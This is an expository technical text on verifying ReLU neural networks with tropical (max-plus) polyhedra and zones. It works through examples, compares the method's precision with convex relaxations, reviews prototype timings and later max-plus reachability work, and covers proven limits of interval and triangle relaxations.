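The other description is a finite list of generating points v₁, …, vₚ. The polyhedron is their tropical hull, the set of all points max(λ₁ + v₁, …, λₚ + vₚ) where the largest of the weights λᵢ is 0. Unbounded polyhedra also need generating rays, but the sets in this section are all bounded.

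### A zone is the hull of n + 1 points

A zone on n variables consists of bounds xᵢ − xⱼ ≤ cᵢⱼ, where an extra variable x₀, fixed at 0, covers the bounds on single variables. The zone is closed if every bound is as tight as the others allow. Joswig and Kulas (2008), in *Tropical and Ordinary Convexity Combined*, give the example

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 2, x1 − x2 ≤ 1.

The list has no upper bound on x2 − x1, but adding x2 ≤ 2 to −x1 ≤ 0 gives x2 − x1 ≤ 2. Finding the tightest such bound for every pair of variables is a shortest-path problem, which the Floyd–Warshall algorithm solves. *Computing the Volume of Polytropes* (2025) expresses this step as a tropical sum of matrix powers.

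A bounded, closed zone on n variables is the tropical hull of n + 1 points:

- A has every variable at its lower bound.
- Bₖ, one for each variable, has xₖ at its upper bound uₖ and every other variable as low as the difference bounds then allow, at xᵢ = uₖ − cₖᵢ.

In the example these are A = (0, 0), B₁ = (2, 1) and B₂ = (0, 2).

The hull of these points stays inside the zone, because adding a constant to both sides of an inequality such as xᵢ ≤ xⱼ + cᵢⱼ and taking maxima preserve it. The hull also contains every point x of the zone, as the combination that gives A the weight 0 and each Bₖ the weight xₖ − uₖ, which is never positive. Coordinate i of this combination is the largest of the lower bound on xᵢ and the values xₖ − cₖᵢ. None of these exceeds xᵢ, and the one with k = i equals it, so the combination is x.

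The saving over an ordinary list of corners can be enormous. Joswig and Kulas call a bounded zone a polytrope and report that it can have as many as C(2n, n) ordinary corners. With 10 variables that is 184,756 corners, compared with 11 tropical generating points. (They define the tropical sum as a minimum instead of a maximum. That gives different generating points for the same zone, but the same number of them.)

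### Unions of zones

Among bounded sets, zones are the tropical polyhedra that are also convex in the ordinary sense. Any other bounded tropical polyhedron is a union of finitely many zones, as Develin and Sturmfels proved in *Tropical Convexity*. That union is not convex in the ordinary sense, so *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks*, by Goubault and Putot, lists tropical polyhedra among the non-convex abstractions.

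For example, the graph of the ReLU over [−1, 1] is exactly the tropical segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), whose points have the form (max(−1, t), max(0, t)) with t ≤ 1. Two points therefore generate the graph with no over-approximation. The triangle relaxation of the graph has area 0.5, and the tightest zone containing it has area 1.

### Exact ReLUs and inexact affine maps

In ordinary geometry, affine maps are exact and the ReLU loses precision. In max-plus algebra it is the other way round.

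Suppose x = max(λ₁ + v₁, …, λₚ + vₚ), with the largest weight equal to 0. Then

max(0, x) = max(λ₁ + max(0, v₁), …, λₚ + max(0, vₚ)).

The zeros on the right contribute the largest of the weights, which is 0, so the two sides agree. A verifier can therefore apply a ReLU layer to a tropical polyhedron by applying it to each generating point, and the new points generate exactly the image. It doesn't have to split on the signs of neurons or relax unstable ones.

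Zones lose precision on affine maps. For example, the graph of h = wx for x in [−1, 1] is a line segment with no area, but the tightest zone around it has area 4w(1 − w) for w between 0 and 1, 4(w − 1) for w above 1, and 4|w| for negative w. The zone is exact only when w is 0 or 1. When w = −1, it is the whole square [−1, 1]² and retains no relation between x and h.

Other tropical polyhedra can enclose the graph more tightly than the zone at w = −1, but none can equal it. Any tropically convex set that contains the falling diagonal also contains the triangle above it, with corners (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), because each point (x, h) of this triangle is the coordinatewise maximum of (x, −x) and (−h, h). No finite set of points generates the triangle, since the set would have to include every point of the diagonal. *Tropical convex hulls of polyhedral sets* (2019) points out that some ordinary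 polytopes are tropically convex but not finitely generated. Subdividing the input interval brings the enclosure closer to the triangle.

### Networks as tropical rational functions

A tropical polynomial is the maximum of finitely many terms c + a·x, where the entries of a are non-negative integers. It is convex. Division in max-plus algebra is ordinary subtraction, so a tropical rational function is the difference of two tropical polynomials and need not be convex.

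Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018) proved in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* that the tropical rational functions are exactly the functions that ReLU networks compute when the weights are integers, the biases are real numbers, and each activation has the form max(h, t) for a constant t. Setting t = 0 gives the ReLU, and t = −∞ gives a neuron without an activation.

For one layer, the proof moves the negative weights out of the maximum. The first neuron of the running example becomes

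y1 = max(0, x1 − x2 − 1) = max(x2, x1 − 1) − x2,

a difference of two tropical polynomials. The second neuron, max(0, x1 + x2 + 1), is already a tropical polynomial. In later layers, each incoming neuron is a difference f − g. A positive weight keeps f and g in their places and a negative weight swaps them, so the result is again a difference of two tropical polynomials. In the other direction, a network can compute a maximum of r terms by comparing them in pairs. A difference of polynomials with r and s terms therefore needs at most max(⌈log₂ r⌉, ⌈log₂ s⌉) + 2 layers.

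The weights have to be integers only because they become the exponents of the polynomials. For example, max(0, x/2) is not a tropical rational function of x, but it is a tropical rational function of the rescaled input x/2. *Alternating Minimization for Regression with Tropical Rational Functions* (2023) states more generally that a tropical rational function of a rescaled input can approximate any ReLU network arbitrarily closely. Zhang and colleagues also show that every ReLU network can be written exactly as a tropical rational function if the exponents can be any real numbers.

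The theorem identifies the functions a verifier must enclose but does not provide the enclosure. The subtraction in the formula for y1 is not linear in max-plus algebra, and bounding the two polynomials separately would ignore that they share inputs.

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025), in *Relu and softplus neural nets as zero-sum turn-based games*, remove the subtraction by giving every neuron two copies, one for its value and one for the negative of its value. Each negative weight becomes a positive weight between copies of opposite kinds, so all the weights are non-negative. Raising an input of the rewritten network can then never lower an output, so evaluating the network at the input bounds gives bounds on the outputs. For an input box, these bounds are the same as those from interval propagation. Going beyond intervals requires an enclosure that records relations between variables.

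### The tightest zone around an affine layer

Goubault and colleagues enclose the graph of the affine map, which contains the inputs together with the pre-activations, in its tightest zone. Let the layer have m inputs xⱼ in [lⱼ, uⱼ] and n pre-activations hᵢ. Let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the lowest and highest values of hᵢ, and let Δᵢₖ be the largest value of hᵢ − hₖ. These are the tightest zone bounds on the image alone. The graph also needs bounds that link each input to each pre-activation. Subtracting xⱼ from hᵢ only lowers the weight wᵢⱼ by 1, so the same calculation applies, and it gives

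Lᵢ − uⱼ + δᵢⱼ ≤ hᵢ − xⱼ ≤ Uᵢ − lⱼ − δᵢⱼ,

where δᵢⱼ = (uⱼ − lⱼ) · min(1, max(0, wᵢⱼ)).

Without the δᵢⱼ terms, these bounds would follow from the separate intervals of hᵢ and xⱼ, so the size of δᵢⱼ is the improvement over intervals. It is zero for a negative weight, grows with the weight until the weight reaches 1, and then stays constant.

In max-plus form, the zone needs only m + n + 1 inequalities. One contains all the upper bounds on single variables:

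max(x₁ − u₁, …, xₘ − uₘ, h₁ − U₁, …, hₙ − Uₙ) ≤ 0

Each variable then has one inequality that collects everything that bounds it from below. In the next two lines, the maximum runs over every index that does not appear on the right-hand side:

max(lⱼ, hᵢ − Uᵢ + lⱼ + δᵢⱼ) ≤ xⱼ

max(Lᵢ, xⱼ − uⱼ + Lᵢ + δᵢⱼ, hₖ − Δₖᵢ) ≤ hᵢ

The rule for zones also gives m + n + 1 generating points:

- A has every input and pre-activation at its lower bound.
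- Bⱼ, one for each input, has xⱼ = uⱼ, the other inputs at their lower bounds, and hᵢ = Lᵢ + δᵢⱼ.
- Cᵢ, one for each neuron, has hᵢ = Uᵢ, xⱼ = lⱼ + δᵢⱼ, and hₖ = Uᵢ − Δᵢₖ for the other neurons.

A layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons therefore needs 201 tropical inequalities or 201 generating points, while the ordinary description of the same zone has up to 30,300 inequalities. Storage doesn't shrink by the same factor, because each tropical inequality can have around 200 terms and each point has 200 coordinates. The advantage of the tropical form is that the ReLU that follows can be applied to it exactly.

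### The two-neuron network

In the running example, every input interval has width 2. The only negative weight is on x2 in the first neuron, so δ₁₂ = 0 and the other three δ values are 2. The formulas give five generating points, and applying the ReLU to their pre-activations gives the last column.

| Point | (x1, x2) | (h1, h2) | (y1, y2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | (0, 0) |
| B₁ | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
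| B₂ | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C₁ | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| C₂ | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) |

(Goubault and colleagues print −1 instead of 1 for x₁ in C₁ and C₂, which contradicts their formula.) A and B₁ are not points of the graph. For example, the input (−1, −1) gives the pre-activations (−1, −1), not (−3, −1).

The output (0, 1) lies on the tropical segment from (0, 0) to (0, 3), so the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) generate the output enclosure. The ordinary convex hull is the triangle with these corners, but the tropical hull is larger. It is the trapezoid with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 3). Its area is 2.5, and all of the surplus comes from the affine step.

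Over a tropical hull, the difference of two coordinates reaches its minimum at a generating point. Here y2 − y1 is 0, 0 and 3 at the three generating points, so it is never negative on the hull, and P1 follows. Goubault and colleagues' program uses this fact about differences to compute the smallest zone around a tropical polyhedron, then checks the property on that zone with a linear program. A sum of coordinates can reach its maximum away from the generating points. The largest value of y1 + y2 at a generating point is 3, but the trapezoid also contains (1, 3), where the sum is 4.

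| Enclosure | Area | Bound on y1 − y2 | Bound on y1 + y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles with linear programming | 2.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Tropical polyhedron | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Ordinary convex hull | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| True output set | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The tropical polyhedron and the linear program's hexagon have the same area, but only the tropical polyhedron proves P1, because the area it adds to the exact output set lies away from the line y1 = y2. This tropical polyhedron is a trapezoid formed by a single zone, so it is convex in the ordinary sense, and the proof doesn't depend on non-convexity. The proof works because the zone includes the bound h1 ≤ h2, which the ReLU preserves.

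### P2 and the claim about convex enclosures

P2 concerns x1 and y1, and the tropical enclosure in these coordinates is not convex in the ordinary sense. The five points project to (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose tropical hull is a segment joined to a triangle. This hull is exactly the set of true pairs. Every point in it satisfies y1 ≤ max(0, x1), so if x1 is at most 0.25, y1 is too, and P2 holds.

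Goubault and colleagues' claim that convex abstractions cannot prove P2 holds only for a single enclosure over the full input box, since plain intervals prove P2 once a verifier restricts x1 to [−0.25, 0.25]. The tropical method's advantage is that it doesn't need a new analysis for the smaller range, because x1 ≥ −0.25 and x1 ≤ 0.25 are tropical inequalities that a verifier can add to the enclosure it already has.

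Goubault and colleagues' program does not exploit this, because it checks properties on the smallest zone around the tropical polyhedron. This zone is convex in the ordinary sense and looser than the convex hull. It allows y1 = 1 at x1 = 0, so the program proves P1 but not P2. Goubault and colleagues suggest minimising over the tropical polyhedron itself using integer programming, but leave this to future work.

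The exact result for P2 also depends on x1 having weight 1. Only that weight changes in the next table, which lists the largest y1 that each enclosure of the full input box allows when x1 lies in [−0.25, 0.25].

| Weight of x1 | True maximum | Tropical enclosure | Ordinary convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The convex hull is tighter with a weight of 0.5, and the two bounds are equal with a weight of 2. Interval propagation on the restricted box gives the true maximum in all three cases.

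### What sums of variables add

A zone relates an input to a pre-activation only if the weight between them is positive. For h1 = x1 − x2 − 1, the zone's bounds −4 ≤ h1 − x2 ≤ 2 follow from the intervals for h1 and x2 alone. The sum h1 + x2 is more informative because it equals x1 − 1, which always lies between −2 and 0. Goubault and colleagues therefore give a second version of the method, based on the tightest octagon around the graph, which also bounds the sum of any two pre-activations and the sum of any input and any pre-activation.

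Giving each variable v a partner v⁻ that stands for −v turns the sum v + w into the difference v − w⁻, so the octagon becomes a zone in twice as many variables. This zone has 2(m + n) + 1 generating points, or nine in the running example.

Only the points where each variable and its partner add up to zero belong to the octagon. That condition is linear in ordinary arithmetic but not in max-plus algebra, so the octagon is the intersection of a tropical polyhedron with an ordinary linear subspace. Without that subspace, the generating points describe a larger set. Dropping the partner coordinates from the nine points leaves (−3, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 3) as the generators for (h1, h2). These again generate the zone of area 12, although the octagon around the pre-activations is exact, with area 8.

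A verifier therefore has to use the sum bounds before it discards the partners. For two ReLUs, it can use the identity

max(0, h1) + max(0, h2) = max(0, h1, h2, h1 + h2).

In the running example, the octagon bounds h1 by 1, h2 by 3 and h1 + h2 by 2, so y1 + y2 is at most 3, its true maximum. Adding this bound to the trapezoid reduces its area from 2.5 to 2.

The gain is larger for the pair of neurons used to compare the triangle and semidefinite relaxations, y1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and y2 = max(0, x1 − x2) with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The true maximum of y1 + y2 is 2, and those relaxations bound it by 3 and about 2.41. The zone version gives 4, because it allows both pre-activations, h1 and h2, to equal 2 at once. The octagon includes the bound h1 + h2 ≤ 2, and the identity then gives the exact maximum. Goubault and colleagues tested the zone version on this network and found correct ranges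 for each output but no significant relation between them. They note that relaxing the two ReLUs jointly also gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2 but takes more computation.

Sums also make weights of −1 as easy to handle as weights of 1. When an input has a weight of −1, 0 or 1, an octagon exactly matches the set of possible pairs of that input and the pre-activation. Goubault and colleagues expect tropical methods to be particularly well suited to ternary networks, which use only these three weights and need less memory than ordinary networks.

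## Subdivision, depth and cost of tropical enclosures

A tropical enclosure of one layer loses precision only in the affine step, because it represents the ReLU that follows exactly. Splitting the input intervals reduces this loss. Deep networks are harder to enclose, since the loss recurs at every layer and combining the layers takes much more computation than enclosing one.

### Cutting the interval of one input

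Take an affine function f(x) = λx + m on [a, b] and cut the interval at points cₖ into N pieces. Goubault and colleagues enclose the graph over each piece in its tightest zone, then take the smallest tropical polyhedron that contains all N zones. The result has the three max-plus inequalities of the uncut zone plus one for each cut. The form of the new inequality depends on the slope:

- **λ ≤ 0:** 0 ≤ max(x − cₖ, y − f(cₖ)). Since f never increases, a point of the graph to the left of the cut has a height of at least f(cₖ).
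- **0 ≤ λ ≤ 1:** y − f(cₖ) ≤ max(0, x − cₖ). To the left of the cut, y is at most f(cₖ). To the right, y rises no faster than x.
- **λ ≥ 1:** x − cₖ ≤ max(0, y − f(cₖ)). This is the previous case with x and y exchanged.

The polyhedron has N + 2 inequalities and at most N + 2 generating points, so its description grows slowly with the number of cuts.

Subdivision improves precision only to a limited extent. For f(x) = −x on [−1, 1], the uncut zone is the whole square, with area 4. A cut at 0 adds the constraint 0 ≤ max(x, y), which removes the lower left quarter and leaves an area of 3. With N equal pieces the area is 2 + 2/N, so as N grows the region shrinks toward the triangle above the falling diagonal, which has area 2. Every tropically convex set that contains the graph must contain this triangle. For other slopes, too, the cuts trim the zone on only one side of the graph and remove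 less than half of its area. Goubault and colleagues note that the octagon version of their method is not one-sided in this way.

A verifier can avoid the limit by keeping the N zones separate. For f(x) = −x, the zones are N small squares with a total area of 4/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. But the verifier then has to carry N sets through the rest of the network.

### Cutting several inputs

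With more than one input, there is no explicit formula for the smallest tropical polyhedron around all the pieces. Goubault and colleagues instead give a list of valid inequalities that is easier to compute. Most of them resemble the scalar ones, with one inequality for each combination of input, neuron and cut. For example, the first neuron of the running example, h1 = x1 − x2 − 1, has weight −1 on x2. Cutting x2 at 0 adds

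0 ≤ max(x2, h1 + 2),

so h1 is at least −2 whenever x2 is negative.

Other inequalities involve several inputs at once. For example, if h is the average of x1 and x2, then h ≤ max(x1, x2). Further inequalities come from lower bounds on the sum of several neurons. In the running example, h1 + h2 ≥ −2, so for any u1 and u2 that add up to −2, at least one of h1 ≥ u1 and h2 ≥ u2 holds. This is the max-plus inequality 0 ≤ max(h1 − u1, h2 − u2). These inequalities add some information about sums to a description that otherwise contains only differences.

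The list of inequalities is far shorter than a list of all the pieces. For example, halving the interval of each of 100 inputs creates 2^100 boxes, but a layer with 100 neurons has only 10,000 inequalities that each relate one input to one neuron.

### The running example at equal numbers of pieces

Goubault and colleagues report that subdivision reduces the area of their output enclosure for the running example from 2.5 to 1.5, and then to 1.25 with further subdivision. They describe the first step as a cut of x1 at 0, but this cut leaves the area at 2.5, because the inputs with x1 ≥ 0 already produce the outputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), whose tropical hull is the whole trapezoid from the analysis without subdivision.

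The reported areas match those obtained by cutting the range of x2 instead, into two and then four equal pieces, with a separate enclosure for each piece. For x2 in [−1, 0], the generating points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and their tropical hull has area 1.5. For x2 in [0, 1], neuron 1 is never on, and the enclosure is the exact segment from (0, 0) to (0, 3). For any even number N of equal pieces, the total area is 1 + 1/N, which approaches the true area of 1 as N grows. Adding inequalities to a single tropical polyhedron can't bring its area close to 1, because any tropically convex set that contains the true outputs has an area of at least 2.5.

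The area of 1.25 is smaller than the area of the true output set's convex hull, which is 1.5, so no single convex enclosure can match it. But convex verifiers can also cut the input box, as branch and bound does, so a fair comparison gives every method the same pieces. The table shows the area of the union of the enclosures when x2 is cut.

| Enclosure of each piece | 1 piece | 2 pieces | 4 pieces |
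|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 3 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Triangles with linear programming | 2.5 | 1.72 | 1.5 |
| Tropical polyhedron | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Convex hull | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The convex hulls are exact after a single cut, and relaxing the two neurons jointly is enough to compute them here. The tropical enclosure is tighter than separate triangles once x2 is cut. It also proves P1 without any cuts, while the triangles still allow y1 − y2 to reach 0.6 even with four pieces.

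### From one layer to the next

For a deeper network, Goubault and colleagues start with the input box and repeat five steps for each layer:

1. Compute the smallest box around the current layer's values.
2. Enclose the next affine map over this box in a tropical polyhedron, as for a single layer, and apply the ReLU.
3. Embed the old and new polyhedra in a common space with one coordinate for each neuron under consideration. A neuron that a polyhedron says nothing about can take any value there.
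4. Intersect the two polyhedra.
5. Project the result onto the layers of interest, usually the inputs and the newest layer.

The first step loses precision because a box discards all relations between neurons. The intersection restores those relations, but only after the verifier has enclosed the affine map without using them.

Goubault and colleagues illustrate this by adding a second layer to the running example:

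z1 = max(0, u1) with u1 = y2 − y1 − 1

z2 = max(0, u2) with u2 = y1 − y2 + 1

The box around the first layer's outputs has y1 in [0, 1] and y2 in [0, 3]. Over this box, the bounds from the affine map include −2 ≤ u1 − y2 ≤ −1, −2 ≤ u2 − y1 ≤ 1 and u2 − y2 ≤ 2. In the last bound, equality holds at y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, a point in the box that no input produces.

The intersection adds the relation y1 ≤ y2 from the first layer. Since u2 − y2 = (u2 − y1) + (y1 − y2), the upper bound on u2 − y2 falls from 2 to 1, its true maximum. Similarly, the lower bound on u1 − y1 rises from −3 to −2.

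The bound on u2 doesn't improve. The final enclosure allows u2 = 2 when y1 = y2 = 1, though the correct value there is 1, so it allows z2 to reach 2 instead of 1. Ruling this out requires the equation u2 = y1 − y2 + 1, which involves three variables, but each constraint in a zone involves at most two. The first layer's enclosure was precise enough, because it gives y1 ≤ y2, which implies u2 ≤ 1. Replacing it with a box before the second affine map caused the error. The linear program with triangles allows y1 − y2 up to 0.75, so it bounds z2 by 1.75. The linear program is looser than the tropical enclosure on P1 but tighter on the second layer.

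### Why the two descriptions are costly

The algorithm needs two descriptions of a tropical polyhedron, a list of inequalities and a set of generating points. Intersecting two polyhedra is hard with generating points, but with inequalities the verifier only has to join the two lists. For projection, the verifier can drop the unwanted coordinates of each generating point, whereas Goubault and colleagues have no simple way to project a list of inequalities.

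Embedding is easy in both forms. With inequalities, each new coordinate gets the coefficient −∞, which removes it from every maximum. With generating points, the obvious method makes two copies of every point, one with the new coordinate at its lower bound and one with it at its upper bound, so k new coordinates turn p points into p · 2^k. Goubault and colleagues prove that the upper-bound copy is necessary only for points that have no other generating point below them in every coordinate. A zone has one such point, where all variables are at their lower bounds. Adding two coordinates to the running example's five points therefore gives seven points instead of 20.

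The double description method keeps both descriptions and converts between them as needed, but the conversion time can grow exponentially. Ordinary polyhedra have the same problem, so most practical verifiers use restricted shapes that need only one description.

### What the experiments measured

Goubault and colleagues wrote two prototypes. One uses the double description method and runs on polymake, a system for computing with polyhedra. The other is a C++ program called nntrop that uses only generating points. The table shows some of their running times on a 2.5 GHz laptop processor. The controllers came with Sherlock, an existing verifier for networks in control systems.

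| Network | Hidden layers | Neurons | Generating points only (s) | Both descriptions (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 | 4 | 0.006 | 1.83 |
| Running example with second layer | 1 | 6 | 0.011 | 4.34 |
| Quadcopter controller | 1 | 69 | 0.2 | 470 |
| Oscillator controller | 1 | 105 | 0.75 | 815 |
| Car controller | 1 | 506 | 105 | – |
| Deeper test network | 5 | 59 | 0.195 | 1,682 |

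On the oscillator controller, the C++ program was about 1,100 times as fast as the polymake code. Not all of this difference comes from the choice of description, because the polymake code is also slowed by using exact fractions and by being written in Perl, an interpreted language. The C++ program does extra work to handle octagons, which double the number of variables. But on the network with five hidden layers it skips the intersection between layers, so it was solving an easier problem there and may have returned a looser enclosure. The paper reports only times for the controllers, so the experiments don't show whether the bounds were tight enough to verify anything useful about them.

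The C++ program took about 35 seconds for a full run on a network with one hidden layer, 100 inputs, 100 neurons and random weights between −2 and 2. The tropical analysis took 6 of those seconds. The time grew with the cube of the number of neurons, partly because the program compares every pair of coordinates at every generating point to find the smallest zone around the polyhedron. At this rate, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons would take almost ten hours.

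Two small networks provide evidence about precision. The first has 13 neurons, two inputs and eight outputs. Its first seven outputs all range over [0, 2], and the eighth is always 0. The zone-based analysis found the exact range for four of the eight. It gave [0, 4] for three others, including one that is simply max(0, 2x1), and [0, 6] for the remaining one. Goubault and colleagues attribute the errors to sums of neurons, which zones don't represent.

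The second network computes y1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and y2 = max(0, x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The zone version gave no useful relation between the two outputs, but it did relate them to the inputs, for example through y1 ≤ x1 + 1 and y1 ≤ x2 + 1. Together these two bounds are at least as tight as the upper bound of the triangle relaxation, y1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which is their average. They are also the upper faces of the neuron's convex hull over both inputs.

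Its bound of 4 on y1 + y2 is looser than the 3 from relaxing each neuron separately (1-ReLU) and the exact 2 from relaxing both together (2-ReLU). The paper also gives 2 as the 1-ReLU bound, but separate triangle relaxations can't produce it. 2-ReLU also captures the relations between inputs and outputs, so it is the most precise of the three.

### Later work and current benchmarks

Recent work on tropical polyhedra mostly studies systems that are linear in max-plus algebra. These systems describe the timing of events that depend on one another, as in factories and railway networks. If a machine can start its next cycle only when parts from several other machines have arrived, its starting time is a maximum of sums. Unlike a neural network, such a system has no ordinary affine step that forces an over-approximation.

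*On the Computation and Approximation of Backward Reachable Sets* (Li, Li and Yin, 2026) computes the states from which some choice of control leads into a target set. Earlier methods split the state space into zones, but the number of zones needed to describe one tropical polyhedron can grow exponentially with its number of inequalities. Li and colleagues use unions of tropical polyhedra instead. Their approximation adds only boundary points that strict inequalities would exclude, so it is exact if the target is a tropical polyhedron. They also remove redundant generating points to keep the descriptions short, although for some points they know of no quick test for redundancy.

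Li and Yin (2026), in *On the Computation of Backward Reachable Sets for Max-Plus Linear Systems*, add disturbances that the controller can't predict. They prove that if the target, control and disturbance sets are tropical polyhedra, so is the set of states from which the controller can guarantee reaching the target in one step. Checking a state against the generating points of the disturbance set is enough to cover every disturbance. In their example, two events must occur within one time unit of each other, and a disturbance can delay either to time 3. The planned times are safe exactly when both are at least 2 and they differ by at most 1. Neither paper reports running times or applies the method to neural networks.

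A tropical description isn't always the right choice, even for timing problems. In *On the maxmin-ω eigenspaces and their over-approximation by zones*, Mufid, Patel and Sergeev (2024) study machines that wait for only a fixed share of their parts. The steady states of these systems form sets that are neither convex nor tropically convex, so the paper encloses these sets in zones.

There appear to be no published results from a tropical verifier on neural networks of current benchmark size. The largest network in Goubault and colleagues' experiments had 506 neurons, while verifiers based on joint convex relaxations have handled more than 100,000. Entering the annual verification competition would allow a direct comparison. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, with 16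 regular and nine extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran every tool on standard hardware and used common file formats for networks and properties. The C++ prototype reads Sherlock's format instead, so it would need a new input stage to enter.

Among the enclosures with results on a standard benchmark, the hexatopes and octatopes of Bak and colleagues are the most similar to tropical enclosures, but they are convex in the ordinary sense.

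## Proven limits of convex enclosures

A loose bound can result from the enclosure or from the way the network computes its function. For example, −x + 2 max(0, x) and max(0, x) + max(0, −x) both equal |x|. On [−1, 1], DeepPoly with the lower line z ≥ 0 gives the range [−1, 1] for the first expression and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second.

Anyone verifying a finished network therefore needs to know whether a method gives exact bounds for that network. If the network is still being chosen or trained, they can also ask whether the method gives exact bounds for at least one network computing the same function.

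### Functions that intervals cannot bound exactly

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded set and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range. The same network works for every input box in the set.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that interval analysis cannot always be exact. Their example is a classification task with one input, where the points −2, 0 and 2 have the labels −1, +1 and −1. Ideally, the output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside that range. The function 1 − |x| satisfies this, and the network 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) computes it. For inputs in [−a, a], the true output range is [1 − a, 1], but interval analysis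 gives [1 − 2a, 1], so it cannot prove that the output is positive once a reaches 0.5.

No other ReLU network avoids the problem entirely. By continuity, the output of an ideal classifier must be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network has the same output at two inputs, there is an interval strictly between them for which interval analysis computes an output range containing that value. So for some a < 1, interval analysis cannot prove that the output is positive on [−a, a].

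The loss occurs where the network adds values that depend on the same input. In the example, the two ReLUs output (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. No input produces the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), but intervals include it even for inputs in [−0.5, 0.5], and it also gives a final output of 0.

This is consistent with the approximation theorem. With a tolerance of 0.01, there is a network for which interval analysis proves that the output is positive for every a below 0.99. However, the known constructions need ever wider networks as the tolerance shrinks.

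Network depth also limits what interval analysis can prove. Suppose the points are 2 apart, their labels alternate, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. Mirman and colleagues show that with one hidden layer, interval analysis cannot prove robustness to input changes of up to α once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points for α = 0.5. A network with one hidden layer can still classify any number of such points robustly.

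These impossibility results assume real arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2025) proves that they do not carry over to floating-point networks. For any target function, some floating-point network computes the function's rounded version and has exact interval bounds on every box within [−1, 1]^d, where d is the number of inputs. The result holds for most common activation functions. It also holds with no activation function, because rounding makes floating-point addition and multiplication non-linear. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

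### Which functions each relaxation can handle

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) study which functions can be computed by a single ReLU network for which each relaxation gives exact bounds on every input box. They consider continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, since these are exactly the functions that ReLU networks compute. The table covers functions of one input.

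| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Joint hull of a whole layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some continuous piecewise linear functions of two or more inputs cannot be encoded by any ReLU network for which the triangle relaxation gives exact output bounds on every input box. This is true even among functions that are both monotone and convex. It also holds for intervals and DeepPoly, which are looser.

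For monotone functions, the construction uses steps. A step that rises from 0 at x₀ to β at x₁ and then stays level is

β − max(0, β − k · max(0, x − x₀)),  with k = β/(x₁ − x₀).

The inner ReLU cuts off values below 0, and the outer one cuts off values above β. Interval bounds on the resulting step are exact because each operation is monotone and depends on a single varying value. Any increasing function is a constant plus a sum of such steps. All the steps are lowest at the left end of the input interval and highest at the right end, so adding their intervals gives the exact range of their sum.

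A convex piecewise linear function of one variable is a linear function plus one ReLU term for each point where the slope changes. Each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its point, with the linear part adjusted to match, so k slope changes allow 2^k networks. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, because the hulls of convex functions of one variable add up to the hull of their sum. DeepPoly with its lower slope fixed at 0 is exact only for the network in which every ReLU is active on the side away from the function's minimum. This is why DeepPoly bounded only one of the two expressions for |x| exactly.

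Joint relaxations can handle every function in the table because a single hidden layer is enough to compute each one. The output is then a linear function of the hidden values and the input, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull. The argument also works for networks with several inputs, as long as they have only one hidden layer.

### The maximum of two numbers

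The simplest function that defeats the triangle relaxation is the maximum of two inputs. On the box [0, 1]², a network can compute it as

max(x1, x2) = x2 + max(0, x1 − x2).

The pre-activation x1 − x2 ranges over [−1, 1], so the triangle's upper side gives max(0, x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding x2 gives the upper bound (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. The exact range is easy to compute by evaluating the function at (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the function increases in both inputs.

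Using a different ReLU network does not help. Baader and colleagues prove this by looking at a very small box around a point on the diagonal x1 = x2. Any finite ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so they can choose the point and the box such that each ReLU either keeps its sign throughout the box or changes it exactly on the diagonal. On this box, they replace the whole network with one of the form

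b + w₁x1 + w₂x2 + α max(0, x1 − x2)

without loosening its triangle bounds. The only function of this form that equals the maximum is x2 + max(0, x1 − x2), which has the same error as before, scaled to the size of the box. No network can therefore have exact triangle bounds on every box.

A joint relaxation reaches the true maximum by using the inequality

max(0, x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2,

which holds because both inputs are at most 1. Adding x2 to both sides gives an upper bound of 1. Mao and colleagues point out that the relaxation has to include x2, which passes through the layer in a stable neuron. The k-ReLU method groups only unstable neurons. There is just one here, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and returns 1.5.

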